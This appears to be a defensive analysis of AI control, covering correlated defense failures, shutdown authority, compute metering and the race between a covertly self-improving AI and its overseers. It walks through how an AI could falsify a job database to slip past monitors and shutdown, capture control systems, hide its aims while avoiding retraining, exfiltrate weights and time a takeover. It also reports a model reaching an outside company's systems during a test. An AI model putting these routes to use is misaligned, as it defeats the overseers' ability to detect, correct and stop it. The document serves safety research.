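Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind by judging how seven techniques for making AI systems safe by training or design would fare under seven adverse conditions. Training a model on feedback from people, training it on feedback from another AI, and training it under the supervision of a weaker system are among the easiest techniques to adopt, and these three share almost all their weaknesses. A sudden jump in capability could defeat all three, and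 so could a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their ratings are judgments rather than measurements. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm from a misaligned AI. But the same two conditions would weaken those safeguards too. A sudden jump in capability could overwhelm defenses that had worked on earlier models, and a deceptive AI would try to look normal to its monitors. If training fails, the remaining defenses might therefore be more likely to fail as well.

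### From a false record to no shutdown

A single false record could defeat most of the defenses without the AI having to attack each one. Suppose an AI in its developer's data center gains control of the database that lists approved jobs.

1. The AI adds an entry assigning 160 chips to a routine research project, and starts an unauthorized copy of itself on them.
2. Detection software compares the chips in use with the database. They match, so it raises no alert.
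3. A monitoring model reads the job's description and activity log, which the AI has also altered, and finds nothing wrong.
4. Checks on the chips find them in the right building, with a customer whose identity the cloud company has verified.
5. The developer pays the bill as usual, so the bank has no suspicious payment to investigate.
6. An engineer notices some odd network traffic and asks for a shutdown. The manager looks up the job, sees that it is approved, and refuses.
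7. The shutdown system is in perfect order, but nobody uses it.

In this example, the AI bypasses seven checks but has to break into only one set of records. The defenders might have stopped it if the monitor had received its data directly from the chips, or if the manager had asked the project's supposed owner whether the job existed.

### Making the defenses independent

OpenAI's report on the July incident concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping but independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an attacker would have to get around all of them at the same time. Every way of making the controls independent has a drawback and still leaves them with something in common.

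| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost | What the defenses may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | An AI that takes over the main machines | Duplicate equipment | The source of the data |
| Separate staff | One person's error or stolen login | Salaries and slower investigations | Training and assumptions |
| Offline records | Later changes to the logs | Storage and slower searches | Entries that were false from the start |
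| Different vendors | A flaw in one product | Extra fees, and more companies with access to private data | Mistakes common to the industry |
| Shutdown that needs no alert | A failure of detection | Interruptions to legitimate work | Renewals based on false records |

**Hardware and records.** A log on a disconnected machine, or on storage that allows additions but no changes, preserves a record of what happened before an AI took control. It does not help if the entry was already false when the AI wrote it. Defenders can check entries against physical measurements that an AI may find harder to alter, such as electricity use, but this catches only large discrepancies. The 160 chips in the example would use about 0.1% of the power of a 100-megawatt data center, which normal variation could easily hide.

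Defenses bought from different companies can still share flaws. In 1998, backup water pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee failed from a common cause even though some ran on electric motors and others on steam turbines. Both types had problems with the packing that seals the shaft. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) likewise concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent joint failures.

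Writing N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but language models have made this much cheaper, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Running several versions still costs money. A second monitoring system as large as OpenAI's would raise the overhead from about 20% to 40% of the computing power that the monitored work uses. If that system came from a competitor, OpenAI would also have to let the competitor's model read its research.

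Dung and Mai recommend favoring techniques that have different weaknesses from the leading ones, even if they fail more often. In their ratings, the techniques with the fewest weaknesses also have the highest "safety tax", which mainly means the resulting AI systems would be less capable. Companies in a race are unlikely to accept this, but Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

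**Some shutdowns don't need an alert.** A job can be set to stop if nobody renews its permission, as with expiring chip licenses, or if the control system fails, as with OpenAI's Control Room. In the earlier example, where three responses depended on one alert, the AI escaped 10.1% of the time. An independent expiry rule that worked only half the time would cut this to about 5%, while a fourth response to the same alert would reduce it far less. But the rule would be useless if staff renewed every job out of habit or relied on the same false database.

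Operators could also wipe their machines on a fixed schedule and reload them from a clean offline copy, even if nothing looked wrong. They would have to simultaneously wipe every machine the AI could reach, or it could move from machines not yet wiped to those already cleaned, and this would cause regular outages.

**Authority.** Several authorities could share the power to order a shutdown. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing to act on a real threat and a 1% chance each year of ordering a needless shutdown, and their mistakes are independent.

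| Who can order a shutdown | Chance of missing a real threat | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of three together | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Letting any one of three authorities act alone makes sense for pausing a single job, where a false alarm does little harm. Requiring two of the three to agree is better for closing a cloud region. This reduces both false alarms and missed threats compared with relying on a single authority, but it takes longer. If all three get their evidence from the same logs, they are likely to make the same mistake.

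### Capturing the controls

A system that can stop every AI in a company, or license every advanced chip in the world, is itself worth attacking. OpenAI's report assumes that models may try to attack "the control environment itself" and calls for extra safeguards to prevent, detect and limit such attacks. An AI that took over such a system could exempt its own copies, switch off the tools defenders use to search for it, or hide the evidence. A government or company insider could misuse the same system to disable rivals.

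Whether a central control is worth this risk depends on how likely a takeover would be without it. Suppose the control cuts the chance of takeover to a fifth of what it was, unless an AI captures it, in which case the AI is certain to win. If the chance without the control was 92%, as in the 50-route model, the control does more good than harm unless the chance of capture is above about 90%. If the chance without it was only 5%, a 4% chance of capture is enough to cancel the benefit. Building a powerful control early, when the danger is still small, could therefore increase the risk unless its builders can protect it very well.

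An AI may not have to capture the control. If a system stops all work whenever it breaks down, an intruder could keep causing breakdowns until frustrated staff turned off the automatic stop. Staff should need outside approval to turn it off, and the system should have a backup that runs different software.

Dividing control among several keyholders makes capture harder. If any order needs two of three keyholders, and an AI has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one, it has a 2.8% chance of being able to issue false orders. It would also have to disable two keyholders to block a genuine order. But if all three keys use the same signature method, a single mathematical weakness could let the AI forge all three signatures. The keyholders could reduce this danger by using methods based on different mathematics, or by meeting in person to approve the most drastic orders, which would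 be slower but would not depend on cryptography.

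## Whether these defenses can act in time against a rapidly self-improving system

Even defenses that share no weakness will fail if the AI gives them nothing to react to until it has won. Bostrom described such an AI in *Superintelligence*. People improve it at first, until it becomes better at AI research than they are and starts improving itself. It then hides its abilities and aims in a phase he called "covert preparation", and acts openly only once it no longer needs secrecy. Bostrom called the rise to superintelligence fast if it took minutes, hours or days, which would leave people almost no time to respond.

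### An AI that acquires nothing unusual

For today's AI companies, the pessimists' argument goes like this:

1. An AI works as a researcher on its developer's own chips, where its job is to make better AI.
2. It improves itself, or builds successors that share its goals, through jobs that the developer has approved.
3. It behaves well in every test, because it knows that misbehaving would get it retrained or switched off.
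4. When it is confident of winning, it acts faster than companies and governments can respond.

The developer assigned this AI to improve AI, so it does not need to falsify a list of approved jobs, and checks on its chips, payments and resource use find nothing wrong. The shutdown switch works, but nobody has a reason to use it until the AI acts, and by then the AI may have disabled it.

Parts of AI self-improvement already exist. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control some of the computing power Google uses to develop its next Gemini models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. If so, no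 one at the company would find a large amount of AI-led research suspicious.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger in their book with a story about an AI called Sable, which makes its plans on its developer's chips while the engineers think it is doing mathematics. But Sable later copies itself to outside machines and needs money and human helpers, and somebody might notice any of these. The argument is strongest when the AI can skip those steps, and the two sides disagree about whether it could.

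### What the AI would still have to do

In the scenario from Karnofsky's 2022 essay, the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. But people could switch those computers off, so the AI systems would try to set up a base of servers safe from human interference. To do that, they would have to copy their weights, obtain hardware and protect a site, which would expose them to the defenses described in earlier sections.

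The AI could do without a separate base if its first strike left nobody able to shut it down, or if people protected its servers because they had come to depend on it. The first would require a very fast and thorough attack, and the second would probably take years.

The AI also risks being exposed by its early versions, which are less capable and more likely to make mistakes. If each of ten versions has a 20% chance of doing something that reveals its aims, the chance that none does is only 11%. If that 20% chance instead halves with each version, as the AI gets better at hiding, the AI goes undetected through all ten 65% of the time. Most of the defenders' chance of catching it then comes from the first three versions, so they should investigate early signs thoroughly instead of waiting for clearer ones.

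Recent evidence on whether AIs can hide misbehavior is mixed. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a METR researcher observes that current AIs still seem bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Rein warns that this evidence is useful only if the AI cannot tamper with the systems that record and display it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Defenders' advantage over early versions may therefore not last long.

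### Metering the developer's own chips

Self-improvement takes computing power, even when existing hardware is enough. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute inside the company, such as by running unauthorized training or using excessive compute to research ways around safety measures. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

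The simplest tool would be a meter that compares the chip-hours available each day with the total that approved jobs used or that sat idle. Any difference would need an explanation. A developer with a million chips has 24 million chip-hours a day. If its accounts are accurate to within 1%, an AI could use 10,000 chips around the clock and stay within the margin of error.

If each of those chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take the AI about 290 days. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the company's Jared Kaplan. If better methods cut the operations needed to a sixth, the run would take about 48 days. With accounts accurate to 0.1%, the AI would have only 1,000 chips, and both runs would take ten times as long. Accurate accounts thus give defenders more time, even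 if no one is caught.

A meter measures how much computing a job uses, but not what the job is for, so the records would show no discrepancy if the AI improved itself within an approved project. Clymer and colleagues therefore also recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after agents take over most of the work. They also say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess this evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. This would help against the covert AI, but it would slow research to a pace that people can follow, which a company in a race has a strong reason to reject.

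The proposal is also late. Clymer and colleagues want metering in place by the time agents automate most internal research. They define this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If agents already make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as one estimate suggests, Anthropic has passed that point. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the safety practices they had in mind would take more than two years to prepare.

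### How fast AI is improving itself

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work and wrote most of the production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible if AI does much of the work without yet making the whole process much faster. The October report is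 better evidence about speed because it rests on measurements.

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

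These figures are uncertain. The main measurement, a benchmark index, gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other analyses of the data give from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

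Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments, and experiments need chips. If labor and chips are equally important, and x is how many times as much work researchers get done with the same chips, methods improve faster by a factor of

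√x

Improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

The square root is also a reason to doubt that self-improvement will suddenly become explosive. For methods to improve 100 times as fast on the same chips, researchers would need to get 10,000 times as much work done, even before the easy ideas ran out. Copies of the AI could supply the labor, but they would take chips away from experiments. The limit could be even tighter if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, a case Kwa considers on the forum LessWrong. If that work used to take half of researchers' time and gets no faster, even instant coding can only double the pace.

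But both calculations assume the AI needs as many experiments as people do. A system that could predict which experiments were worth running would make more progress with the same chips. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, to change its predictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 at less than 4%. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able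 to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Most of the dates from the different forecasting methods fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods depend on METR's estimate and others use figures that Anthropic or its staff reported. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, many of the forecasts will be wrong together.

### What keeps the risk low now

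Faster progress matters a great deal for safety if limited ability is what currently keeps AI systems from taking over. An October 2026 review by METR suggests that it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do harm without anyone noticing. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from models in use in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

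The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could not examine the safeguards directly.

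Anthropic lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A reassurance based on the models' weakness lasts half as long if they now improve twice as fast.

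### Comparing the clocks

Defenders act in time if

D + C + S < A

where D is the time to detect a sign of trouble, C the time to decide what to do, S the time to stop the AI, and A the time from the first detectable sign until the AI can no longer be stopped. A covert AI can spend years preparing without making A any longer, because the clock starts only when there is something to see.

Defenders' speed has varied widely in recent incidents. In OpenAI's September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic once took about seven months to detect an incident. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside company's systems in January, during a security test that should have had no internet connection. The model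 left a record, but nobody looked at it, and Anthropic missed it in July when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. Anthropic found the incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

In a slow case, an AI might secretly train a more capable successor on 10,000 of its developer's million chips, in a run that takes 290 days. The developer audits its chips every month, and each audit has an independent 20% chance of finding the run. Nine audits take place before the run ends, so the chance that at least one finds it is 87%. If staff then take a week to decide what to do and a day to stop the run, they will usually stop it months before it would have finished.

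If better methods cut the run to 48 days, only one audit falls within that time, and the chance of discovery drops to 20%. Weekly audits of the same quality would raise it to 74%, but a discovery in the last week might come too late for staff who need eight days to respond. In this case, defenders can keep up with faster AI progress if they also audit and decide faster.

Suppose an AI has improved itself through approved work and shown no sign of bad intentions. On a Saturday, it starts copying its weights to outside servers. If the weights take up 10 terabytes and the connection carries one gigabyte a second, copying takes two hours and 47 minutes. OpenAI's full response in September took up to two hours and 48 minutes. At that speed, the AI would finish copying about a minute before the response was complete. A switch that worked within a minute of the human review would stop it with a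 tenth of the weights copied.

The developer could also limit outgoing traffic. At ten megabytes a second, copying the weights would take more than 11 days. This lengthens A without requiring anyone to detect the AI, but the AI might find a way around the limit or shrink its weights first.

A rogue AI is harder to stop in time if it can succeed through computer networks alone. If it could disable power grids and communications within ten minutes, people who need 18 minutes to start reviewing an alert would be too late. Only automatic controls or limits already in place would be fast enough. A plan that depends on a pathogen or robots takes much longer, because someone has to make and move physical things. The AI could hide some of that work in legitimate medical or industrial projects, and defenders would then see the first clear sign only near the end. Route-specific defenses are most valuable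 on the routes that take minutes, because defenses that target the AI itself have the least time to work there.

Governments act much more slowly than companies. The pending chip bill would give officials up to a year to impose a location-checking requirement. At twice the historical rate, AI would make two years' worth of progress in that time. Clymer and colleagues call this problem "adaptation lag". They suggest that developers quickly tell governments about dangerous capabilities in models used internally, and that new laws let officials intervene rapidly.

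### Making it costly to wait

Defenses can help even if they never detect a covert AI, because they affect when it acts. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of winning if it acted today, and each month of preparation adds five percentage points. Every month it waits, there is also a chance r that somebody discovers it, retrains it or replaces it with a model that does not share its goals. If it waits m months, its overall chance of winning is

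(1 − r)^m × (0.10 + 0.05m)

until preparation reaches 100%.

| Monthly risk of waiting (r) | Best time to act | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | After 17 or 18 months | 40% |
| 20% | After two or three months | 13% |

Raising the monthly risk that a rogue AI is caught or replaced makes it act sooner, when it is weaker. An early attempt that failed would also give people clear evidence of the danger. Frequent audits and regular model replacement would raise the monthly risk, but replacement helps less if the AI being replaced also trains its successor.

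Fast self-improvement weakens this defense. If each month of preparation added 30 points instead of five, the AI would need only three months to be sure of winning, and even with r at 20% it would succeed 51% of the time. The AI may also misjudge its odds. An overconfident AI would act too early. This would help defenders, but some people might die in the failed attempt.

### Where the two sides disagree

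Both sides can accept that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would win. They disagree about whether people could notice and stop it before it gained that advantage.

| Question | Pessimists expect | Others expect | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI improve very fast on the chips a developer already has? | Yes, because better methods replace experiments | No, because experiments still take chips and time | The pace of progress at a company whose supply of chips stays fixed |
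| Can early versions hide their aims? | Yes, once they understand that people are testing them | Some will make mistakes that people notice | How often auditors find goals that other researchers have deliberately hidden in a model |
| Can the AI win without outside resources? | Yes, or it needs them only at the very end | No, it needs a safe base and physical work | Exercises that track what each step of a plan requires |
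| Will people act on an early sign? | No, because they will explain it away | Yes, if they have agreed on rules in advance | How quickly staff stop a system in unannounced drills |

Some of this evidence should already exist inside the companies. METR saw intermediate measures of progress at Anthropic and details of its bottlenecks, but could not publish them. Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could speed up its competitors. The concern is reasonable, since faster competitors would also leave defenders less time, but governments could examine the data in confidence.

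Whether a system has hidden aims is the hardest of these questions to settle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests. How much a clean result should reassure people depends on what share of deceptive models the test would catch. If they initially see a 20% chance that a model is hiding dangerous goals, and the test would catch half of such models, a pass should lower their estimate to 11%. If the test would catch only one in 20, the estimate should fall only to 19%. Researchers can measure the catch rate on models they have deliberately made deceptive, but a more capable AI might be much better at hiding its goals than any of those models.
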